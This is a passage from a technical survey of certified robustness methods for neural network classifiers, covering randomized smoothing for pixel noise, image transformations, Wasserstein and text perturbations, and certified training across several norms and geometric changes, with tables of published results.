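Certifying a large radius requires many copies. Even if the network assigns every copy the same class, 100 copies certify a radius of at most 1.50σ, and 100,000 copies certify at most 3.81σ.

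Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter tested a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images, using 100,000 copies of each. They certified 49 per cent of the images at radius 0.5, 37 per cent at radius 1 and 12 per cent at radius 3. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Each certificate took 110 seconds. No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet at the time.

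Random sampling works poorly for the l-infinity ball, and *GSmooth* (2022) cites earlier analyses showing that it gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. An ImageNet image cropped to 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The largest l-infinity ball inside an l2 ball of radius 0.5 therefore has a radius of only 0.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level.

### What the certificate guarantees

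The certificate applies to g and says nothing about f on its own. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote.

Computing g's answer exactly would take infinitely many copies, so a deployed program can only estimate it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's program abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction and abstained on 12 per cent of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's answer, but can make the vote close enough that the program abstains.

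An unlucky sample can also produce a false certificate. In these experiments the probability of this was at most 0.1 per cent per image, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. A stricter limit reduces the certified radius only slightly. When 100,000 copies all agree, for example, lowering the limit to one in a million reduces the radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

### Noise on the parameter

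Brightening an ImageNet image by 0.4 moves it an l2 distance of 155, far beyond any of these radii, but a single number describes the change. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) therefore adds the noise to that number instead of to the pixels. For brightness, g returns the most common prediction over copies of the image, each made brighter or darker by a random amount β.

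This works for changes that compose. Write ψ_β for adding β to every pixel. Then

ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_{β+γ}(x),

so an attacker who brightens the image by γ only shifts the noise by γ. The same formula now gives a range of brightness: g is robust for every γ between −σΦ⁻¹(p) and σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.4 and p = 0.867, that is ±0.44, however many pixels the image has.

The equation fails if the program clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, because darkening a clipped image does not restore the lost detail. A certificate for exact brightness changes therefore does not cover an overexposed photograph.

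*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, extended the idea to other changes that compose, including Gaussian blur. Blurring an image with squared width α and then β is the same as blurring it once with α + β. Smoothing needs no approximation here, whereas a deterministic verifier has to enclose a curved set of blur kernels.

Blur can only increase, so Li and colleagues drew the noise from an exponential distribution, which is never negative. Let its mean be m. Adding α to exponential noise gives the same distribution as keeping only the noise values above α. A share e^(−α/m) of the values lies above α. If the network errs with probability at most 1 − p overall, it errs on at most a share (1 − p)e^(α/m) of those values. This stays below one half as long as

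α < m · ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

To certify α = 36, the network must classify 99.96 per cent of blurred copies correctly if the noise level m is 5, 98.6 per cent if m is 10 and 91.7 per cent if m is 20. Li and colleagues certified 0, 51.6 and 48.4 per cent of ImageNet test images at these levels. More noise lowers the required percentage but makes the images harder to recognise. Accuracy on unchanged images fell from 63.4 to 59.2 to 53.2 per cent as m rose.

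### Rotations that do not quite compose

Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees, because the program interpolates twice. Fischer and colleagues handle this interpolation error with two nested votes. The outer vote is over copies of the image rotated by random angles. An inner vote over versions with added pixel noise decides each copy's class and makes it robust within some l2 radius E. If the l2 norm of the interpolation error never exceeds E, the inner vote gives the same class whether the image was rotated once or twice, so the formula for changes that compose exactly applies to the angle.

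One way to find E is to estimate it from a sample of images, though a small share of images will then have a larger error. Another is to bound the error for each test image separately. With an E that held for 99 per cent of images, Fischer and colleagues certified 50 per cent of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but only 6 per cent on the full dataset. Using separate bounds and 200 random angles instead of 50 raised the full-dataset figure to 16 per cent. These figures correct a programming error in the conference version. They hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random, because computing the largest error over all angles took too long for ImageNet, and Fischer and colleagues instead used the largest error over ten random angles.

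Deterministic certificates for rotation face a further problem when a deployed system receives an image that someone may already have rotated, and does not have the original. This does not matter for an l2 ball, since a ball around the altered image contains the original. But rotating an altered image back does not exactly restore the original, so a proof about further rotations of the received image may not cover the original. Fischer and colleagues addressed this by computing lower and upper bounds on every pixel of all possible originals. For 81 per cent of MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, they certified that the original would get the same class. The pixel bounds were too loose for larger datasets.

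Li and colleagues avoid the nested votes by using only pixel noise. They rotate the original image to N evenly spaced angles and compute an l2 radius around each result. The l2 balls cover every rotation in the range if none is further from its nearest sample than the smallest radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 at every sampled angle, for example, that radius is 1.16.

To check this distance, the method compares each sampled rotation with many intermediate ones and uses a limit on how fast the image can change to cover the angles in between. One CIFAR-10 setting used 556 sampled angles and 200 comparison points in each gap. Of the roughly 111,000 resulting rotated images, only 556 need a vote. The distance bound holds for every angle, even if an attacker chooses the worst one. It also does not depend on the network, so a developer can reuse it for other networks.

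The table shows results on 500 ImageNet images, in per cent. The undefended network classifies 74.4 per cent of the unchanged images correctly.

| Change | Smoothed, unchanged images | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared width up to 36 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Brightness ±40% | 72.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Translation up to 100 pixels | 72.6 | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
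| Rotation ±30° | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling ±30% | 50.8 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For blur and brightness, smoothing made the classifier far more robust with only a modest loss of accuracy. For rotation, it provided a guarantee but almost no extra accuracy under attack, and for scaling, the undefended network did better under attack than the smoothed one. Rotation and scaling both require adding noise to the pixels, which reduces accuracy much more than adding noise to a parameter.

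### Moving brightness between pixels

Shifting a pen stroke by one pixel changes many pixel values a lot, but it moves the brightness only one pixel. The Wasserstein distance between two images with the same total brightness is the smallest total of brightness moved times distance moved needed to turn one into the other. In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, Levine and Feizi (2019) developed what they describe as the first certified defence designed for this distance.

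The key is to describe a change by flows between neighbouring pixels. In a row of pixels, let fᵢ be the brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel i + 1, with a negative sign if it moves the other way. Then

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + fᵢ₋₁ − fᵢ.

In the row (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), moving 0.1 from the first pixel to the third requires flows f₁ = f₂ = 0.1 between adjacent pixels and gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The Wasserstein distance between the two rows is the l1 norm of the flows, |f₁| + |f₂| = 0.2. All images within Wasserstein distance ρ of the original therefore come from flows in an l1 ball of radius ρ. In a two-dimensional image, flows also run between rows, and the distance counts steps along rows and columns.

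Flows compose exactly by addition. The matching noise is Laplace noise on each flow, because shifting the noise by an l1 distance ρ raises its probability density at any point by a factor of at most e^(ρ/b), where b is the noise scale. The certificate then has the same form as for blur, ρ < b · ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

A deterministic verifier could also use the flows. By the dual-norm formula, a linear function w·x can fall by at most ρ times the largest difference between the weights of neighbouring pixels.

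Levine and Feizi reported that smoothing gave much better resistance to Wasserstein attacks than an undefended baseline. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) reports that smoothing on time series helped a little against small attacks but gave no reasonable defence at a Wasserstein distance of about 0.06.

### Random edits to text

For text, the noise can hide words at random. Suppose each copy of a 100-word review keeps only ten random words and hides the rest. If an attacker replaces two words in the review, a copy contains neither of them with probability (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) ≈ 0.81. The attack doesn't affect those copies, so it can change at most 19 per cent of the vote. A class with more than 69 per cent of the vote therefore keeps its majority.

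This certificate holds for any replacement words, so it needs no list of synonyms. It also doesn't require bounds on attention. The same calculation works for changes to a few pixels. But the network must be able to classify a review from a tenth of its words. Insertions and deletions also need a different kind of noise, because they change the length of the text.

### Noise that follows the data

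*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, by Niazi, Anani and colleagues, derives the noise from data, whereas each of the methods above starts from a change that somebody has written down. For an input x, the method finds the 500 most similar images in a dataset and computes their covariance matrix, which records how they differ from one another. It then adds normally distributed noise whose covariance is σ² times this matrix. On photographs of faces, this noise changes smiles, skin tone or hair, while ordinary pixel noise produces grain.

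If the program divides each direction by the neighbours' standard deviation in that direction, the noise becomes equal in all directions and the l2 formula applies. In the original space, the certified ball becomes an ellipsoid. Suppose the neighbours' standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.867 as before, the ellipsoid extends 1.11 from its centre in the first direction and 0.056 in the second.

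The table gives certified accuracy for detecting smiles in 100 CelebA photographs and for labelling the pixels of faces in CelebAMask-HQ, in per cent.

| σ | Smiles, ordinary noise | Smiles, data-based noise | Pixels, ordinary noise | Pixels, data-based noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93 | 92 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| 0.10 | 72 | 92 | 90.5 | 94.0 |
| 0.50 | 45 | 92 | 26.9 | 84.3 |
| 1.00 | 45 | 86 | 27.0 | 67.8 |

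The 45 per cent is not real robustness, because under heavy noise the classifier mostly answers "no smile".

The size of the noise explains only part of the gap. At σ = 1, ordinary noise has a typical length of 388, compared with 60 for data-based noise. When Niazi and colleagues shrank ordinary noise to the same length as data-based noise, the share of photographs certified rose from 45 to 80 per cent at σ = 0.5, but was only 47 per cent at σ = 1. Restricting the shrunken noise to the directions in which the neighbours vary raised the result at σ = 1 to 82 per cent. Scaling it to the variation in each direction added the last four points, or four photographs. Unlike Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, they did not train the networks on noisy images, which probably hurts ordinary noise most.

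These percentages describe a narrow guarantee. Five hundred neighbours vary in at most 499 independent directions, out of 150,528 for these photographs, so the ellipsoid has no thickness in the others. Even a tiny change to one pixel will usually fall outside it. The proof also keeps the noise fixed at the covariance calculated for x, so the certificate does not cover a deployed system that would find different neighbours for an altered image and use different noise. The method also needs data in which nearby images differ in meaningful ways. Aligned portraits meet this condition better than ordinary photographs, where an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

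### Sampling compared with deterministic proofs

Smoothing's main advantage is that it works on networks of any size and architecture. Deterministic methods for rotation have reached TinyImageNet, where they certified about 13 per cent of test images against rotations of up to 5 degrees after certified training. With smoothing, Li and colleagues certified 30.4 per cent against rotations of up to 30 degrees on full-size ImageNet. The gap is smaller for simpler perturbation sets. For example, a deterministic verifier has handled the line segment between a sharp and a blurred image on a ResNet18.

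A deterministically verified network needs much less computation to use, because it runs once per prediction, whereas a smoothed classifier runs from a hundred to many thousands of times. Certification can also be faster. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, Li and colleagues, using smoothing, certified 70.6 per cent of 500 images, usually in less than 200 seconds each. The deterministic verifier of Yang and colleagues certified 63.2 per cent in less than half a second each.

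Yang and colleagues also object that a probabilistic method can declare a vulnerable set robust, which may be unacceptable in a car. This is correct, but the probability of such an error is known, and reducing it takes little extra computation. Deterministic proofs can also fail, through rounding or programming errors, and nobody can quantify that risk. The dependence on the vote seems a more serious limitation. A car has little time to run its network thousands of times per camera frame, and it needs a fallback for frames on which the vote is too close.

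A new perturbation set is easy to add if its changes compose, because smoothing then needs only a suitable noise distribution and a short calculation. Otherwise, somebody has to bound the error, which for rotation takes the same kind of limit on pixel changes that DeepG needs. *GSmooth* describes the methods of Fischer and colleagues and of Li and colleagues as limited to simple transformations that are easy to analyse. A learned generator can extend smoothing to some of the others, as when Wong and Kolter smoothed over latent vectors, but the proof then depends on the generator.

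A smoothed classifier's certificate also depends on the kind of noise used for smoothing. A vote over brightness changes gives no certificate for blur, and a vote over both needs a network that recognises images with both kinds of noise applied together. When Li and colleagues combined blur, translation, brightness and contrast in one vote, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 32.8 per cent, even with a much smaller range of blur and translation than in the table. A deterministic verifier, by contrast, can check one unchanged network against each set in turn.

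## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to another?

A proof for one perturbation set also covers every set inside it. It guarantees nothing about changes outside the set, although the network may still withstand them. Checking whether it does requires another proof, or at least an attack.

### Converting between norms

For a change δ to n numbers,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n ‖δ‖∞.

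The first chain holds because the largest squared entry is one term in the sum of squares, and because the square of the sum of absolute values equals the sum of squares plus nonnegative terms. In the second chain, ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n ‖δ‖₂ follows from applying Hölder's inequality to the absolute values of the entries and a vector of n ones. The last step holds because each of the n squares is at most the largest one.

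An l-infinity ball of radius ε contains the l1 and l2 balls of the same radius. The largest l-infinity ball inside an l2 ball of radius ε has radius ε/√n, where n is the number of input values. Inside an l1 ball of radius ε, the largest has radius ε/n. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and √n is about 55. The table shows the largest balls that three typical certificates cover.

| Certificate | l1 radius covered | l2 radius covered | l-infinity radius covered |
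|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| l2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009 (2.3/255) |
| l1, 1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.0003 (0.08/255) |

Inclusion gives even weaker guarantees for image transformations. If a 28 × 28 pixel image is black on the left and white on the right, with a sharp edge between, moving the edge one pixel to the right turns 28 white pixels black. The l-infinity distance is 1, so a certificate for ε = 0.1 gives no information about the shifted image. With bilinear interpolation, a shift of s pixels changes each of those 28 pixels by s, so the certificate covers shifts of up to a tenth of a pixel.

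The inclusion argument does not work in the other direction, because the shifted images form a line with no thickness, which cannot contain a ball of any size. A proof for every shift of up to ten pixels would not cover a tiny change to a single pixel.

### Combining two certificates

If a network is robust on an l1 ball and on an l-infinity ball around the same image, it is robust on their union. The union contains an l2 ball, whose radius follows from a short argument. A change outside both balls has at least one entry larger than ε∞, and its absolute entries add up to more than ε₁. The shortest such change has one entry of about ε∞ and spreads the rest evenly over the other entries, so the l2 radius is

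√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(n − 1)).

For CIFAR-10 with ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, this is 0.037. The l1 certificate alone already gives 0.036.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, found that the two certificates cover much more when the margin between the classes is an affine function. Together they then cover the convex hull of the union of the two balls, which contains an l2 ball of radius 0.125 in the same example.

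Dual norms explain most of this gain. Let the margin be m at the original image and m + w·δ after a change δ. Robustness on the l1 ball means that ε₁ max |wᵢ| < m, and robustness on the l-infinity ball means that ε∞ Σ |wᵢ| < m. Then

‖w‖₂² = Σ wᵢ² ≤ max |wᵢ| · Σ |wᵢ| < m²/(ε₁ε∞).

Over an l2 ball of radius √(ε₁ε∞), the margin falls by at most √(ε₁ε∞) ‖w‖₂, which is less than m. This radius does not depend on the number of pixels. When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, it equals the radius that Croce and Hein derive, and otherwise their formula gives a slightly larger radius.

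A ReLU network is affine only in regions where no ReLU input changes sign. Croce and Hein's certificate therefore uses the distance from the input to the nearest edge of its region, or to the decision boundary if that is closer. Outside the region, a network could be robust on both balls and still misclassify points that are in their convex hull but in neither ball. A verifier based on linear bounds can cover these points if it treats the union of the balls as one input set, because its proofs always hold on the convex hull of that set, whereas proving robustness on each ball separately does not cover them.

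Croce and Hein also trained networks to keep both kinds of boundary far from the training images, in l1 and l-infinity distance. On CIFAR-10, they certified 35.4 per cent of 1,000 test images as robust in all three balls, with radii of 2 for l1, 0.1 for l2 and 2/255 for l-infinity. Attacks showed the true share was at most 36.2 per cent. With each of the ten other training methods they tested, they could certify no more than 2 per cent. But their network classified only 53 per cent of unchanged images correctly, compared with 77 per cent after ordinary training.

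### Certified training for several norms

In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) introduced CURE, a group of methods that train one network on l2 and l-infinity perturbations together. For each norm, CURE runs an attack to find an adversarial point, puts a small box around it and computes interval bounds over the box. These bounds do not cover the whole l2 or l-infinity ball, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training.

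The simpler versions of CURE add the losses for the two norms, use only the larger one, or apply each norm to half of every batch. The full version uses the larger loss and also penalises differences between the output bounds for the two norms on images that the bounds for one norm already certify. It then compares each layer's update with the one that ordinary training would make, and mixes in the ordinary update where the two point in similar directions.

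The table shows CIFAR-10 results as percentages of test images. The verifier was α,β-CROWN. "All three" is the percentage of images certified for every norm. CURE did not train on l1 changes.

| Training | Unchanged | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| l2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE, larger loss | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
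| CURE, half of each batch | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| CURE, full version | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE, fine-tuned from l-infinity | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

Training on one norm carried over poorly to the other at these radii. The full version of CURE lost about two points on l-infinity changes and gained 22 on l2 changes. Fine-tuning an existing l-infinity network gave the best combined result with a fifth of the training epochs, but reduced accuracy on unchanged images by more than eleven points. On MNIST, an epoch of the full version took 153 seconds, compared with 89 for l-infinity training alone.

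The conflict depends on the radii. With radii of 2/255, 0.25 and 0.5, l-infinity training alone certified 60.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images on all three balls. The full version of CURE raised this to 61.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 79.2 to 76.0 per cent, so there was little reason to use it at these radii.

Part of the apparent conflict may also come from the verifier. α,β-CROWN uses the exact l1 or l2 ball when it bounds a linear function of the input, but it approximates each ReLU separately, which can lose much of the benefit of using the exact ball. The l-infinity network may therefore be more robust to l2 changes than the 6 per cent figure implies. Jiang and colleagues do not report attacks on these networks that would settle the question.

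### From noise to image transformations

On some tasks, a classifier cannot be robust to both l-infinity noise and small shifts. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) constructs such a task, with one strong feature at a known position and many weak features elsewhere. Small l-infinity noise can reverse the weak features, so a classifier robust to noise must rely on the strong one. But a shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones, so a classifier robust to shifts must ignore those positions. The proof applies to this artificial task, and real images may have features that survive both changes.

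Similar conflicts have appeared in experiments on real networks. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformations transferred poorly to other changes and sometimes made networks more vulnerable to them.

Balunović and colleagues, who developed DeepG, compared six ways of training an MNIST network to withstand translations of up to two pixels in each direction. "Augmented" means they randomly shifted the training images by up to four pixels. PGD, a gradient-based attack, and DiffAI, the certified training method of Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, both address l-infinity noise. The last three columns leave out misclassified images.

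| Training | Accuracy | Attack succeeded | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 52.0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Augmented | 99.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 46.5 |
| PGD | 98.9 | 45.5 | 0 | 20.2 |
| DiffAI | 98.4 | 51.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| PGD and augmented | 99.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 77.0 |
| DiffAI and augmented | 98.0 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 66.0 |

Noise training alone hardly helped against translation. Training on shifted images made the translation attack fail far more often, and adding noise training then let the verifier certify many more images. A plausible reason is that a verifier has to enclose the shifted images in a larger set, and the extra images in that set look like noise.

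The ordinary network is robust on at most 48 per cent of the images, because the attack succeeded on the rest. Both networks in the last two rows have certified shares above that, so they are more robust. Their ranges, 77 to 99 and 66 to 94 per cent, overlap, so the table does not show which of the two is better. Their order by certified share depends on the verifier, because intervals certify more images for the DiffAI network and DeepG certifies more for the PGD network.

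### Training on the transformations themselves

Certified geometric training (CGT), developed by Yang and colleagues, puts the transformation into the training loss. Ideally, the loss would cover every part of the parameter range, such as every small interval of angles, but this would be far too slow. CGT instead picks a random parameter θ for each batch and uses only a short interval around it, from θ − ν to θ + ν:

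loss = κ · ℓ(f(x_θ)) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(f̂(X_θ)).

Here x_θ is the image transformed by θ, and X_θ is the box of pixel values for the whole interval. The function f̂ uses interval arithmetic to find the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for every other class, and ℓ is an ordinary classification loss. Over many batches, the random intervals spread across the entire range. The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, while ν grows from zero.

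A larger ν makes proofs easier but lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Yang and colleagues tried five values of ν for CIFAR-10 with rotation and shearing. From the smallest value to the largest, accuracy on unchanged images fell from 73.5 to 66.6 per cent. Certified accuracy rose from 45.6 to 51.7 per cent at the fourth value, then dropped to 50.8 per cent at the fifth.

CGT needs a fast way to compute the boxes because every training step uses new ones. With Semantify-NN's interval calculation, computing the boxes alone for a full training run would take more than a week on MNIST and over two months on TinyImageNet. With FGV's method, an MNIST epoch takes about three seconds.

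Yang and colleagues compared CGT with three simpler methods that all train on randomly transformed images. "Fixed boxes" means interval training on an l-infinity ball around each transformed image. The table gives accuracy on unchanged images, then accuracy certified by FGV, both as percentages of all test images.

| Training | MNIST, translation ±2 pixels | CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° |
|---|---|---|
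| Augmented | 99.4 / 0 | 83.7 / 0.04 |
| PGD and augmented | 99.4 / 0 | 76.7 / 38.8 |
| Fixed boxes and augmented | 98.5 / 82.6 | 62.2 / 46.4 |
| CGT | 99.2 / 89.8 | 80.5 / 63.2 |

CGT's advantage over training on fixed boxes is largest for rotation, where the two kinds of boxes differ most. The fixed boxes let each CIFAR-10 pixel vary over a range of 4/255, or about 0.016. In CGT's boxes for rotation, the widest pixel range in each image averaged 0.0009. Training on fixed boxes therefore makes the network withstand much more noise than the proof requires, which lowers its accuracy.

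These widths also help explain how well geometric training carries over to noise. Jiang and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks trained with CGT against l-infinity changes of 2/255. The network trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees had a certified accuracy of 1.6 per cent. The two trained on combinations of smaller transformations, whose boxes are much wider, reached 32.2 and 33.2 per cent. The full version of CURE reached 61.2 per cent.

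Training on norms carried over better to transformations. The next table shows accuracies certified by FGV on CIFAR-10. The CURE version shown adds the two losses and had the best average of the versions tested. The last column combines scaling of up to 1 per cent, rotation of up to 1 degree and slight changes in contrast and brightness.

| Training | Rotation ±10° | Rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | Four small changes |
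|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 27.8 | 33.2 | 23.3 |
| l2 only | 36.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CURE, sum of losses | 35.0 | 41.4 | 28.2 |
| CGT for each column | 63.2 | 51.0 | 42.3 |

Much of CGT's lead comes from its higher accuracy on unchanged images, 70 to 81 per cent against 51 per cent for the CURE network. For rotation with shearing, the results as a share of correctly classified images are about 81 per cent for CURE and 73 per cent for CGT. The two groups also used different network architectures, so the comparison is approximate.

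The zeros for the l2 network probably reflect the verifier's limits. FGV certified this network on 36.6 per cent of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, so those images are also certified for rotations of up to 2 degrees. Adding 2 per cent of shearing to these smaller rotations is very unlikely to make the network fail on every one of those images. In Yang and colleagues' settings, the parts FGV used had pixel ranges about 80 times wider for the combination than for rotation alone. If Jiang and colleagues used similar settings, the interval bounds were too loose for a network that had not been trained on wide boxes.

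Results for patches varied even more. Against patches of 2 × 2 pixels on CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues certified 0 per cent of images after training on either norm alone, and between 0.1 and 16 per cent after training with different versions of CURE. They tested a BERT text model only with attacks, because certifying it was infeasible. Under one word-substitution attack, its accuracy was 28.4 per cent with CURE and 16.8 per cent with l-infinity training.

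### More robust or easier to verify?

A higher certified accuracy can mean that training made a network more robust, or that it made the network easier for one particular verifier to certify. These explanations are fairly easy to separate on the CIFAR-10 rotation benchmark. Balunović and colleagues trained a network on rotated images and PGD attacks, without interval bounds. Of 100 test images, this network classifies 74 correctly, and Cohen and colleagues certified at most 23 with FGV and 65 with Super-DeepG. The network, images and range of angles were the same, so the whole difference of 42 images comes from the verifiers.

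Balunović and colleagues' random attack found adversarial examples for eight of the 74 images, so at most 66 can be robust. Super-DeepG's result is therefore almost exact, and FGV failed to verify nearly two-thirds of the robust images.

On the network trained with CGT, the two verifiers give nearly the same result over 10,000 images, 63.2 per cent for FGV and 63.1 per cent for Super-DeepG. On the 100 images from the DeepG experiments, Yang and colleagues certified 65 per cent with FGV. Someone who used only FGV would conclude that CGT had raised certified accuracy from 23 to 65 per cent, but both networks reach 65 per cent when each is checked with a suitable verifier.

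CGT's network still classifies more unchanged test images correctly (80.5 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for the older network), and a simple verifier is enough to certify it. But the experiment gives no evidence that it withstands rotation on more images than the older one.

Other comparisons are inconclusive. For rotation with shearing, DeepG certified 39 of 100 images on the older network, and the attack failed on 68. CGT's 51 per cent lies between these numbers, so either network could be more robust. A tighter verifier or a stronger attack would narrow the range.

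Certified training can also make a network easier to verify but less accurate. On their large CIFAR-10 network trained on attacks, Balunović and colleagues certified small rotations for 91.1 per cent of the correctly classified images with DeepG's constraints and for almost none with intervals. On a ResNet-18 trained with DiffAI, they certified 82.2 per cent with DeepG and 77.8 per cent with intervals. However, the DiffAI network classified only 40.2 per cent of images correctly, compared with 83.8 per cent for the network trained on attacks. DeepG therefore certified roughly 33 per cent of all images on the DiffAI network and 76 per cent on the network trained on attacks.

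### Comparing results for different perturbation sets

If one perturbation set contains another, the share of inputs on which a network is robust to the larger set cannot exceed the share for the smaller set. The shares a verifier certifies should follow the same order, but they may not if the verifier uses looser bounds for the smaller set.

The percentages of images certified for two perturbation sets are not directly comparable when neither set contains the other. On TinyImageNet, Yang and colleagues certified 13.1 per cent of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees. They cite an earlier result of 12.7 per cent for the same architecture with an l-infinity ball of radius 1/255. These similar figures do not show that the two tasks are equally hard, because a rotation range of 3 or 10 degrees would have given a different percentage.

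Two networks can be compared on each perturbation set separately if the images, the denominator and the range of changes are the same and the verifier suits both networks. The network that ranks higher on one set may rank lower on another. The ranking can also change with the radius, so *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* recommends testing a wide range of sizes.

Robustness percentages measured separately for each perturbation set also do not determine the percentage of images on which a network is robust to all of them. If a network is robust on 60 per cent of images for one set and 70 per cent for another, it is robust to both on between 30 and 60 per cent. The exact figure depends on how many images fail for both sets, so researchers have to combine the results image by image, as Jiang and colleagues did for the three norms.

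An average over several perturbation sets can hide a complete failure on some of them. The l2 network in the transformation table averages 12.2 per cent, although FGV certified nothing for two of the three sets. The average also depends on which sets the researchers included, and someone who expects only rotated images would learn more from the first column.
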